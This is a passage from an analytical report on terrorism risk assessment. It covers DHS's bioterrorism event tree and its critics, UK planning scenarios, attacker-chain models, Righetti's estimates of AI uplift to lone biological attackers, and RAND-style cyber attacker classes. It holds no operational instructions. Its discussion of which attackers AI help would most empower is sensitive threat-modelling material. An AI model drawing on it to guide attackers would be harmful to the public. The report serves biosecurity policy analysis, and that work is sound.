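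The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends the same method to its member states but lets each state define its own attacker, so two states can follow the guidance faithfully and end up with different attackers. National authorities assess the threats in their own country, screen out those that don't apply to nuclear sites, and turn the rest into a list of attributes. These include motivation, willingness to die, group size, weapons, technical and cyber skills, funding and inside help. The authorities then adjust the list for policy reasons such as cost and the division of duties between operator and state.

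### Assigning probabilities to many attacks

A design basis threat describes what an attacker can do, but not how likely an attack is. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed to estimate both, because in 2004 the White House told it to assess the biological threat every two years to guide spending. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in 2006, used a computer model to rank 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. The results are classified, and most of what the public knows about the model comes from *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of *A Call for Change*, the 2008 review by the National Research Council, an arm of the U.S. National Academies.

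The model is an event tree, a method engineers developed to study reactor accidents. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later stage into the possible next events. Here the starting event is a terrorist group beginning an attempt, which can happen at four different rates. The group then chooses a target, from eight types, and an agent. Later stages cover how it obtains, makes and moves its weapon, with four points at which the authorities might stop the group. The last stages cover repeat attacks and whether anyone detects the release. A separate set of calculations then estimates how many people would die.

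Each route through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way:

probability of scenario = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₇

risk = sum over all scenarios of (probability × deaths)

After three stages there are 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 routes, and after all seventeen there could in theory be about a billion. Many end early because the group fails or the police catch it. DHS counted 1,184 scenarios for one agent and 192,928 for another. Given that the group uses a particular agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. At 50,000 deaths, it would add 0.000005 to the expected number of deaths. No single scenario matters much to the result, because the result is the sum of a very large number of them.

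Experts gave a range for the probability of each branch. The computer drew 500 sets of values from those ranges and ran the tree once with each, so that DHS could report how uncertain the result was.

The tree has no stage for choosing a type of attacker. Differences in attackers' training, money and staff are reflected only in the experts' probabilities, and readers can't separate them out. The National Research Council committee had to infer the attacker in one large outdoor attack scenario from the quantity of material involved. Because this was roughly thousands of times the amount in the anthrax letters, the committee ruled out a deranged individual or a small cell and inferred a well-funded group, perhaps a state-backed one.

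The committee's main objection was that the experts' probabilities stayed fixed whatever the defenders did. Twelve of the model's seventeen stages are decisions by the attacker. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, or developed a vaccine against it, the attackers in the model would still choose it just as often. The National Research Council argued that the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and recommended models in which attackers observe the defences and pick the option that best serves their aims.

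The committee also found arithmetic mistakes, including in how the assessment handled repeat attacks. If a group has a probability λ of succeeding again after each success before somebody stops it, a group that succeeds once will carry out an average of 1/(1 − λ) successful attacks. When λ is 0.9, that average is 10. The formula in the 2006 assessment gave 1.25, and a replacement the contractor later offered gave 91. Because the model multiplied deaths by this number, either formula could distort the harm from repeat attacks by roughly a factor of ten.

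DHS had also divided every result by the total risk, so the figures for all 28 agents added up to 1. The committee pointed out that if deaths from every agent fell by two-thirds, none of these figures would change. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed the criticism with the risk analyst Tony Cox. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagined an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so chooses the third. The defender's ranking has therefore reduced the probability of the top two attacks to zero.

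Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, everyone believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. Analysts who rely on these figures would expect B and spend the whole defence budget on guarding against it, which would cut deaths from B to 100,000. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, which has a 40% chance of happening. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget, so that either attack would kill 200,000, saves 576,000.

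Their most relevant example for the choice of attacker uses invented records of past attacks by two types of attacker.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks easier overall only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks. A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed as B and would strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push both types of attacker towards B, the success rate of each will roughly double. The elite figure for B depends on just eleven attempts, but the example only has to show that averaging over types of attacker can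 reverse the order of dangers.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defended its assessment in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It said its probabilities already accounted for the attackers' intelligence, because the analysts who supplied them had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions. DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It added that a simpler analysis done alongside the event tree had confirmed 75–80% of the ranking.

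DHS's best argument was that the committee's alternative, a model in which terrorists always choose the most harmful option, assumes that they know which option that is. DHS doubted this, since even the U.S. government, after years of work, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Analysts would have to estimate what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and hardly any data exist on that. DHS described the result of using the committee's model as planning for the worst case. The committee had partly conceded this in its report, which described the estimates from its approach as conservative.

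The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll other specialists and review the literature. It sent the two analysts' letter, dated May 2008, to the National Academies as evidence that the profession had not rejected event trees for terrorism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) then defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough, that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk, and that a probability can reflect present knowledge about terrorists just as it can about earthquakes. The group included von Winterfeldt and Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS, so the model's defenders knew it well and had a stake in it.

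Brown and Cox replied that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. This argument is fair for a patient group that studies its options, but weak for attackers who misjudge them. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on biological weapons that harmed nobody, which a model of a perfectly informed attacker would not have predicted. The dispute over method is partly about which attacker to assume. Models in which the attacker optimises suit organised groups and states better than novices, who fail largely because of their mistakes.

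### Planning for a plausible worst case

Emergency planners often care more about the size of an attack than about who carries it out. The British government's National Risk Register covers terrorism along with floods, pandemics and power cuts. For each danger, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version that could plausibly happen once officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. Experts challenge the draft, and officials then score the scenario's likelihood and the harm it would do.

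For the UK's National Risk Register, officials judge the likelihood of a deliberate attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They publish few details of the attackers' capability, for security reasons. In the 2023 edition, they assessed likelihood over two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural disasters. They rated deaths on a scale of five bands, with 41 to 200 deaths in the middle band and more than 1,000 in the highest.

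The American National Planning Scenarios, which the White House's Homeland Security Council drew up in the mid-2000s, were even less tied to a particular attacker. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks, which the planners attributed to a "Universal Adversary", a stand-in for foreign terrorists, domestic radicals, state-backed attackers and, in some cases, disgruntled employees. In one scenario, an anthrax attack causes about 13,000 deaths and injuries. A hospital can use that figure to plan beds and medicines without knowing who was responsible. But a disgruntled employee and a state-backed team have very different chances of causing 13,000 casualties, so the scenario is not evidence that either could.

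DHS used worst cases alongside its event tree. For individual agents, it prepared Material Threat Assessments, which the National Research Council describes as "plausible, high consequence scenarios" for estimating how many people an attack would expose.

Critics complained that planners gave too little thought to whether anyone could carry out such attacks. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999) reported that terrorists working outside a state-run laboratory would face "extraordinary challenges" in causing mass casualties with a biological weapon, but that some chemical attacks would be much less difficult. GAO wanted the government to assess threats and risks formally before investing, because scenarios that overlooked the technical difficulties could misdirect spending. In 2000, GAO officials were still telling Congress that some agencies planned around improbable worst cases.

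In testimony in October 1999, GAO defined mass casualties as at least 1,000 deaths or illnesses and considered only attackers without help from a state programme. An attack that killed 60 people would not have counted. GAO's finding is therefore weaker evidence about a threshold of 50 than it first appears, and it does not apply to groups with government support.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, took the criticism further in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), which the U.S. Army War College published. He accused the organisers of well-known exercises of giving fictional terrorists skills that no real group had shown. One of his examples was Atlantic Storm, a January 2005 exercise in which former senior officials played heads of government responding to a smallpox attack on several countries. The script assumed that the terrorists had already completed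 the hardest part of the attack, and the players spent their time on vaccines and borders.

Leitenberg also feared that such warnings would give terrorists ideas. He cited a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that his side had noticed these weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, by contrast, decided that similar warnings were a trick. Both men were reacting to what their enemies had said about the risk, which is the kind of feedback Brown and Cox had in mind, although neither caused mass casualties with a biological weapon.

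Governments still have good reason to plan for more than what attackers have already done. Before September 2001 nobody had flown hijacked airliners into skyscrapers, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission named a lack of imagination as one of the government's main failures. Planners who insisted on a proven capability would have had no reason to prepare for such an attack. Vaccines take years to develop and hospital capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits for the first successful attack may be unready for it. Much of this preparation also helps against natural epidemics, so the money isn't entirely wasted if the assumed attacker is implausible.

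That argument supports preparing for large attacks, but it doesn't justify treating the attacker in an exercise as a finding about real terrorists, or relying on a single scenario. In 2024, Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry criticised the government for planning mainly around pandemic influenza, and recommended using a wider range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case. The same reasoning applies to attackers, since a plan that works against one well-equipped group may work poorly against a hundred clumsy individuals.

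### How far experts disagree

Both the event tree and the British register need someone to estimate how likely an attack is. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey that asked 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation for the probability of various attacks somewhere in the world. For a biological attack, the average answer was about 20% within five years and 33% within ten. For a nuclear explosion within ten years, the average was 29% but the median was only 20%, because some very high answers pulled the average up. Individual estimates ranged from close to zero to near certainty.

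Averaging experts' estimates hides how much their disagreement matters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack within ten years at 5% and another puts it at 80%. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chances are about 0.5% and 15%. An assessor who switched from the lower estimate to the higher one would multiply the estimated frequency of attacks by almost thirty, without changing anything about the attacker's skill or the weapon.

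No mass-casualty biological attack is known to have occurred in those ten years. That counts against the expert who said 80%, but an estimate of 33% also implied that an attack was unlikely. The answers also don't show why the experts differed. One may have imagined a lone scientist harming a few people, while another imagined a state-backed group harming thousands. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts to argue that expert probabilities for attackers' decisions are no better than random guesses. That conclusion may be too harsh, since Tetlock studied political events rather than terrorist plots, but nobody has shown that experts do better on terrorism.

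### Conclusions about a threshold

When an authority prescribes an attacker, an assessor can reach a definite answer about that attacker. If an organised group with given skills could not kill more than 50 people by a certain route, then a novice with less of everything probably couldn't either. If a novice could, so could the group. But the group might succeed where a novice would fail, so showing that a novice would fail doesn't rule out the group. Findings about uplift don't carry over between attackers in this way, because uplift may be large for a novice and negligible for a state. Even a careful description of the attacker doesn't show how many such people exist or how often they try.

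An event tree can in principle give the yearly chance that some attack kills more than 50 people, but expected deaths alone don't reveal that chance. A 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths and a 0.01% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths both come to one expected death a year, yet the first is a hundred times more likely to cross the threshold. DHS would have had to publish the absolute probability of exceeding a given number of deaths. Its 2006 figures were shares of an undisclosed total, so readers could use them to compare the risk from different agents but not to judge how likely an attack was to cross any threshold.

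A worst-case scenario usually crosses the threshold because it was designed to. An assessor can use it to conclude that an attack of that size would overwhelm a city's hospitals, for instance, but not that the assumed attacker could carry out such an attack. Where officials estimate a likelihood, as in Britain, the estimate applies only to that scenario. If they gave an attack with 5,000 deaths a 1% chance, the chance of some attack with more than 50 deaths would be at least 1%, and probably higher, because smaller attacks by less capable people would also count.

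## Models of biological attack, from lone novices to states

The 2006 event tree could not show whether most of the risk came from a few strong attackers or from many weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a much simpler model to answer that question in *Who Should We Fear More*. Each attacker in their model has one characteristic, power, which covers whatever resources help someone carry out an attack.

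### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

The attack chain in this model has N steps, beginning with the intention to attack and ending with a biological event. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for very weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for very strong ones. Power itself follows a power law, a distribution in which each doubling of power reduces the number of attackers by the same factor, so weak attackers greatly outnumber strong ones. Together, the two assumptions give the relative number of successful attacks at each level of power:

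successes at a given power ∝ number of attackers with that power × (chance of passing one step)^N

As attackers become more powerful, there are fewer of them, and each is more likely to finish the chain. Which effect is larger depends heavily on N, because N is an exponent.

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each step, a state has a 90% chance, and 100 novices try for every state that does.

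| Steps | Novice finishes | State finishes | State's advantage | Novices' share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 6 times | 94% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 19 times | 84% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 48% | 61 times | 62% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 357 times | 22% |

With ten steps, the state's advantage more than makes up for being outnumbered 100 to one, but with three steps it is far too small, and novices carry out almost all the successful attacks. The figures are invented, but they show the same pattern as *Who Should We Fear More*: if a biological attack occurred, the attacker would probably be a powerful one, but weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

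This result concerns who would be responsible if an attack had happened, not how likely an attack is. That likelihood also changes with the length of the chain. In the example, shortening the chain from ten steps to three raises the expected number of successes about thirtyfold, and novices account for nearly all of the increase.

The model treats the steps as independent, which probably makes novices look too weak. Righetti points out, about a similar calculation, that someone who has passed several hard steps is likely to be more capable than average, and so has a better chance at the next one. If one novice in a hundred were as capable as the state, and the other 99 had the usual 50% chance at each step, novices would finish ten steps 0.45% of the time instead of 0.1%. The gifted 1% would account for more than three-quarters of those successes, so an assessor who imagines an average novice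 would miss most of the danger that novices pose.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step is then the main limit on an attacker. A novice with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 1% chance at the fifth has a 0.66% chance overall. An AI model that made the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance to 1%. A model that only raised the chance at the hard step to 10% would raise the overall chance to 6.6%. Counting the steps each model helps with would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous.

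*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the chain to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It presents a subjective judgement that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, and cites Sandberg and Nelson for the idea that this in effect shortens the chain. How much shorter depends on how much easier the steps become. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If the four steps became certain, the chance would be 12.5%, the same as for a chain of three. If the model only raised those four from 50% to 60%, the chance would be 1.6%, about the same as for a chain of six.

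### An objection about the hardest step

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only well-resourced attackers matter, because testing whether a new biological agent will spread is so much harder than every other step. He considers only agents that could cause a global catastrophe, which he argues must spread by themselves and be new to the people defending against them. Whether such an agent will spread depends far more on the population it enters than on its own design, so its makers can't calculate the answer and have to test again after every change. He estimates that this work is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He doesn't expect AI to change that, because the makers lack real-world data, which more computing power can't replace.

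If he is right, the number of steps hardly matters. In the three-step chain, the state is only 6 times as likely to finish as the novice. Adding a fourth step that the state passes half the time and the novice once in 100,000 attempts would make the state almost 300,000 times as likely to finish, and no plausible number of novices could make up for that.

Montague also doubts that states would want such a weapon, since they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations with enough members to fund the testing and enough malice to want the result. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees. Neither is known to have developed anything of the kind he describes, and Aum failed with less ambitious biological weapons, so they are better evidence of motive than of ability.

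He presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, in his summary, argued that weak attackers are each a very small threat but make up most of the danger as a class. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, in which the likely attacker is a powerful one "despite lower-powered actors being far more numerous". Montague seems to have taken their warning about shorter chains for their main finding, perhaps because he thinks biotechnology has already made the early steps easy. He thanks both of them for criticising drafts of his theory, so he may have had their wider discussion in mind. A single very hard step favours powerful attackers in their model too, so his argument strengthens their main result and weakens only the warning.

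Montague supports his claim that testing is enormously difficult with reasoning and examples, not measurements. He argues that a new agent released without testing would almost certainly fail to spread, and that an attacker who kept trying would risk being noticed. Righetti's model gives a release about a one in five chance of becoming an epidemic, but it concerns known viruses, so the two are mostly discussing different weapons. Montague accepts that a known agent can be dangerous, though less so than a new one, because doctors and officials already understand it. His argument doesn't rule out a lone attacker killing 51 people, or several thousand.

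The choice of attacker directly affects policy. Montague would put less effort into controlling access to biological tools, which mainly stops people he considers harmless, and more into intelligence work to find the few large programmes. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls for more intelligence work but gives priority to keeping poorly resourced people away from future weapons, through screening of DNA orders and better safeguards on AI models. It argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Both views fit Sandberg and Nelson's model. The post's concern is that the whole chain will become easy, while Montague expects one link to stay nearly impossible for almost everyone.

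### Estimates for three kinds of lone attacker

Righetti replaced the abstract steps with estimates about real people. His model covers only lone attackers who make a contagious virus and release it. He divides them into skilled individuals, who have doctorates in laboratory biology, and novices, whom he splits into graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The table gives his figures for today and, after the arrow, for a future in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning. The last two rows are products of his figures.

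| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |
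| Share of the risk | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

The number of people is the best supported of these estimates. He took the number of degrees that American universities award each year, multiplied it by the number of graduating classes still of working age, reduced the result to people who could afford the equipment, and scaled that up to a worldwide figure.

He found much less agreement about who could do the laboratory work. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even biology PhDs would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. The estimates he considered for PhDs ranged from about 11%, which he derived from a survey of experts, to the 55–75% that Rose and colleagues gave in 2024. He chose 20% for PhDs (90% interval: 5% to 50%) and 1% for science graduates (0.1% to 4%).

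The figure for graduates doesn't show how much their chance of success depends on how long they persist. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had spent preparing and concluded that roughly half drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, he expects 32% to last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The median expert in the survey thought a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

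If 100,000 graduates each put in at least a month, about 16,000 would stop between three and six months, and 128 of them would succeed. Another 8,000 would stop between six months and a year, with 280 successes, and the 8,000 who lasted a year or more would have 560. The total is close to 1%, but well over half of the successes come from the most persistent 8%. (Righetti's own calculation puts their share at 63%.) Righetti concludes that an AI model would have to speed up novices a great deal within three to six months to have a large effect, because most would have given up by then. Persistence is therefore part of the assumed attacker, alongside training and money, and a graduate who works patiently for two years is a rare and unusually dangerous case.

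Practical obstacles include setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of 581 attempts succeeded. Individuals trying to obtain biological weapons succeeded in only 10 of 48 attempts. Righetti set the novices' chance somewhat above this last rate, since anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than novices in general.

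His summary table labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that PhDs are the most likely to fail. The label must be a mistake. His text defines the quantity as the share who overcome the obstacles and explains that PhDs should have a higher figure because they are better able to do so. He also uses it that way when he multiplies the 33,000 PhDs who could do the laboratory work by 65% to get 22,000. Someone who took the label literally would get almost the same total risk, about 0.17% a year, but would attribute only 36% of it to PhDs and 48% to science graduates, which would change their view of which attacker is most dangerous.

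The report also gives three different values for novices in this row: 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the text. PhDs account for 60% to 75% of the risk today and 12% to 21% after AI help, depending on the value used. With all three values, AI help shifts the risk towards novices.

### Willingness to attack

The most uncertain part of the model is how many people would try. Righetti compared several rates. Case histories suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Recorded plots against American presidents come to about 0.1 per million Americans. The survey's respondents estimated between 1 and 100 per million for biology PhDs, which he thought unreasonably high, possibly because some had misread the question. He settled on 0.3 per million for PhDs, with an interval of 0.03 to 3, and a tenth of that for graduates.

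He thought PhDs would be more willing because they are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. Both reasons are plausible. The main suspect in the anthrax letters case was a specialist, but a single case can't establish a factor of ten.

PhDs are the largest source of risk today only because the model makes them ten times as willing to attack as graduates. A PhD is about 40 times as likely as a graduate to get through both the laboratory work and the practical obstacles, but graduates outnumber PhDs by more than 130 to one. If PhDs were no more willing than graduates, graduates would be the larger source of risk, and PhDs would supply about 19% of today's risk instead of 70%.

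If these rates also apply to people who have no hope of success, they imply two or three serious attempts worldwide each year. People with PhDs would make fewer than 2% of these attempts but account for most of the risk. No known record shows that many attempts, though most would fail early and their planners would have good reason to keep them secret. Police and intelligence services may know of more. Righetti reports that some specialists believed the true number of people in the United States who set out to use a particular poison was more than 30 times the number in public records.

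### The effect of AI help

Righetti's main AI scenario supposes a model that lets an additional 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges would rate satisfactory. He assumes that the model would only double the success rate of PhDs, and that novices would be twice as likely to attempt an attack once they knew the model existed.

In the baseline, he estimates a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI help, his estimate rises to 1.05%, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. If these annual chances stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 1.5% in the baseline and about 10% with AI help.

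Multiplying the figures in the table gives 0.17% and 1.4%, which differ slightly from his published estimates. Those are medians from 100,000 simulations, each using values drawn from the intervals. The distributions have a long tail of high values, so the median result generally differs from the product of the central estimates. The shares in the table are approximate for the same reason.

Novices account for nearly all of the increase in risk. The risk from PhDs doubles, while the risk from science graduates grows 22-fold, because greater ability multiplies it by 11 and greater willingness doubles it again. The PhDs' advantage in ability over graduates shrinks from about 40 times to about 7. The gap also shrinks in Sandberg and Nelson's model when an attack takes fewer steps, but the AI in Righetti's model makes one step much easier instead of removing steps.

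The calculation assumes that AI help with planning leaves the share who get past practical obstacles unchanged, at 67% for PhDs and 33% for novices. Righetti reasons that AI help would attract less capable people to that stage, and that better planning would roughly cancel out their lower ability. The whole increase in risk therefore comes from laboratory ability and willingness to try. Without the assumption that more novices would try, the table's figures would give a risk of about 0.8% a year instead of 1.4%. That assumption, which no laboratory experiment could test, accounts for around two-fifths of the risk in the AI scenario.

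The two intervals overlap, since the baseline could be as high as 1.4% and the AI scenario as low as 0.15%. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people want to cause an epidemic, and if that number is low in the baseline, it is also low in the AI scenario, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI help might make no difference. The estimated sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either yearly chance, though it still depends on the assumed gains in ability and willingness.

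### An epidemic of fixed size

Righetti defines an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years, which is 200 times the casualty threshold. To estimate the chance that a release leads to an epidemic, he multiplied a 40% chance that any known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick the right virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread widely. He rounded the result, 16%, up to 20%.

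From the history of natural epidemics, he estimates that an epidemic that takes off would kill 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He uses the same figure for all three classes of attacker, so the assumed attacker affects only how likely a disaster is. He suggests that later work should vary the harm by attacker, because more sophisticated attackers may be able to make a deadlier pathogen.

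These results don't directly give the chance of more than 50 deaths. By the table's figures, the baseline chance of a release is about 0.9% a year, and one in five releases becomes an epidemic. The model counts those that don't as causing no deaths, although some might kill 60 people, or 6,000. The yearly chance of more than 50 deaths by this route is therefore between 0.17%, if only the epidemics killed that many, and 0.9%, if every release did. The model can't narrow this range because it doesn't estimate how many people a release would kill without becoming an epidemic.

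*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) includes a model in which the size of an attack varies and the attacker is unspecified. The number of deaths follows a power law. If, for instance, attacks became a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, attacks that killed more than 50 people would be 27 times as common as those that killed more than 50,000. An assessor can use a model like this to estimate how common attacks above any given death toll would be. But it doesn't distinguish novices from PhDs, so an assessor can't use it to work out what would happen if AI helped only one of those groups.

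Righetti's median estimate rises from 2,000 deaths per year (90% interval 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). The averages over his simulations would be higher than these medians, because the worst outcomes are much further from the median than the best ones. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using the U.S. Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of about $8.75 million per life. This total isn't comparable to the $1 billion threshold in California's law, because it measures the value of lives lost in an average year, while the threshold applies to property damage in a single incident.

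The size of the epidemic changes only in a third scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance rises a little further, to 1.3%, but the average number of deaths per epidemic quadruples to 10 million, and the yearly estimate reaches about 52,000. Most of the additional harm comes from deadlier epidemics rather than more frequent ones. Montague would find this scenario the hardest to believe for a lone attacker, since it requires AI to predict how a new virus would spread.

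### Reviews by experts and forecasters

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates, which were similar to his but slightly lower.

| | Yearly chance today | Yearly chance with AI help | Deaths per year today | Deaths per year with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
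| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The agreement is some evidence against gross errors, but it is not independent confirmation. The reviewers had read his evidence and were estimating the parameters of his model, so they probably started from his numbers. There were also only eleven of them. They agree with him, though, that AI help of this kind would multiply the risk several times.

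In a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and biological risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These figures are somewhat higher than Righetti's, as expected from questions that were not limited to lone attackers. The fivefold increase is close to his sevenfold one.

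He also used the survey's more detailed answers as evidence for his own parameters, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The experts disagreed widely in those answers, with estimates of a novice's chance of success in the laboratory spanning several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether any known virus could start an epidemic clustered near yes and near no, so a median between the clusters would reflect almost nobody's view. Righetti gave the answers to the epidemic question little weight, partly because some participants seemed to have misunderstood it.

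The respondents did agree on how to rank the attackers. Both experts and superforecasters thought biology PhDs were far more willing than other people to attempt such an attack, and many of their answers implied that PhDs were more than ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. They thought attackers were less likely to overcome practical obstacles than Righetti did, and gave science graduates a median chance of about 10% of overcoming one of them. But the survey asked about graduates in general, and he wanted the figure for those who had already managed the laboratory work.

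### Groups, states and weapons that do not spread

Righetti left out organised groups, state programmes and weapons that do not spread from person to person, and writes that these need separate analysis. Lone attackers have room to improve, which is a sensible reason to study them, but this doesn't establish that they are the largest part of the risk. Al Mauroni writes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the 2020 chain model, and Rebecca Hersman think the field concentrates too much on lone attackers.

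Newer work has kept to similar attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) outlines a risk model with two attackers, a novice with a basic scientific education and a "semi-skilled" person with roughly a master's degree. Both use a known agent against civilians. The paper uses these attackers because they match the wording of AI companies' danger thresholds. This makes the model useful for comparing companies, but not for checking whether they have chosen the wrong attacker.

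A rough calculation suggests how much risk organised groups could add. Rose and colleagues gave a "somewhat capable" group a 40–50% chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen. If one in five successes became an epidemic, as in Righetti's model, each attempt would have about a 9% chance of causing one. One attempt worldwide every 60 years would then match the whole baseline risk from lone attackers. One every nine years would match the risk in the AI scenario, even if the AI gave the groups no help. Aum Shinrikyo is the only terrorist group known to have pursued biological weapons on a large scale in the past few decades, and it is not known to have tried to start an epidemic. One attempt every 60 years may be too high or too low an estimate, but it is not obviously implausible.

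## Models of cyberattack, from petty criminals to states

Biological attacks are so rare that one more attempt every few decades can change an estimate of the risk. Cyberattacks happen all the time and most do little damage, so a large part of the difficulty is deciding how to add up the harm. The attackers also vary more, from a person who sends fake invoices to a government unit that can cut off a region's electricity.

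### Five classes of attacker

Modellers have borrowed a scale that researchers at RAND published in 2024 to describe who might steal an AI company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The scale has five classes of operation, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these classes to people, so that an OC3 attacker is one who can carry out operations up to OC3. The table sets their descriptions beside the four types of attacker.

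| Class | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur criminal working alone | Several days and up to $1,000 | Novice |
| OC2 | One to three people | About $10,000 | Skilled individual |
| OC3 | A criminal group of about ten experienced professionals | Several months and up to $1 million | Organised group |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | A state's resources | State programme |
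| OC5 | The top-priority cyber unit of a leading state | A state's resources | State programme |

The match is approximate, especially for OC2. Someone who buys stolen passwords and uses them to blackmail a law firm needs some skill, but far less than a doctorate requires.

Stealing model weights requires breaking into one of a few well-guarded companies, so the most capable attackers are the most dangerous. But a fraudster can try millions of strangers and needs only the careless ones to respond. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adapts RAND's scale to people who use AI against third parties, with five tiers that run from low-skill attackers who try enormous numbers of victims (AT1) to state operators (AT5). The paper changes the assumptions about resources and capability, so its AT3 matches RAND's OC3 only approximately. Both are roughly a professional gang that holds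 companies to ransom.

### Nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, victim and method, and chose nine combinations to model in detail. They favoured attacks that are already common. They left out duplicates and combinations they thought unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

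| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud by email against small and medium-sized firms | Rises, by more than in any other scenario |
| OC2 | Data theft and blackmail using bought login details | Rises |
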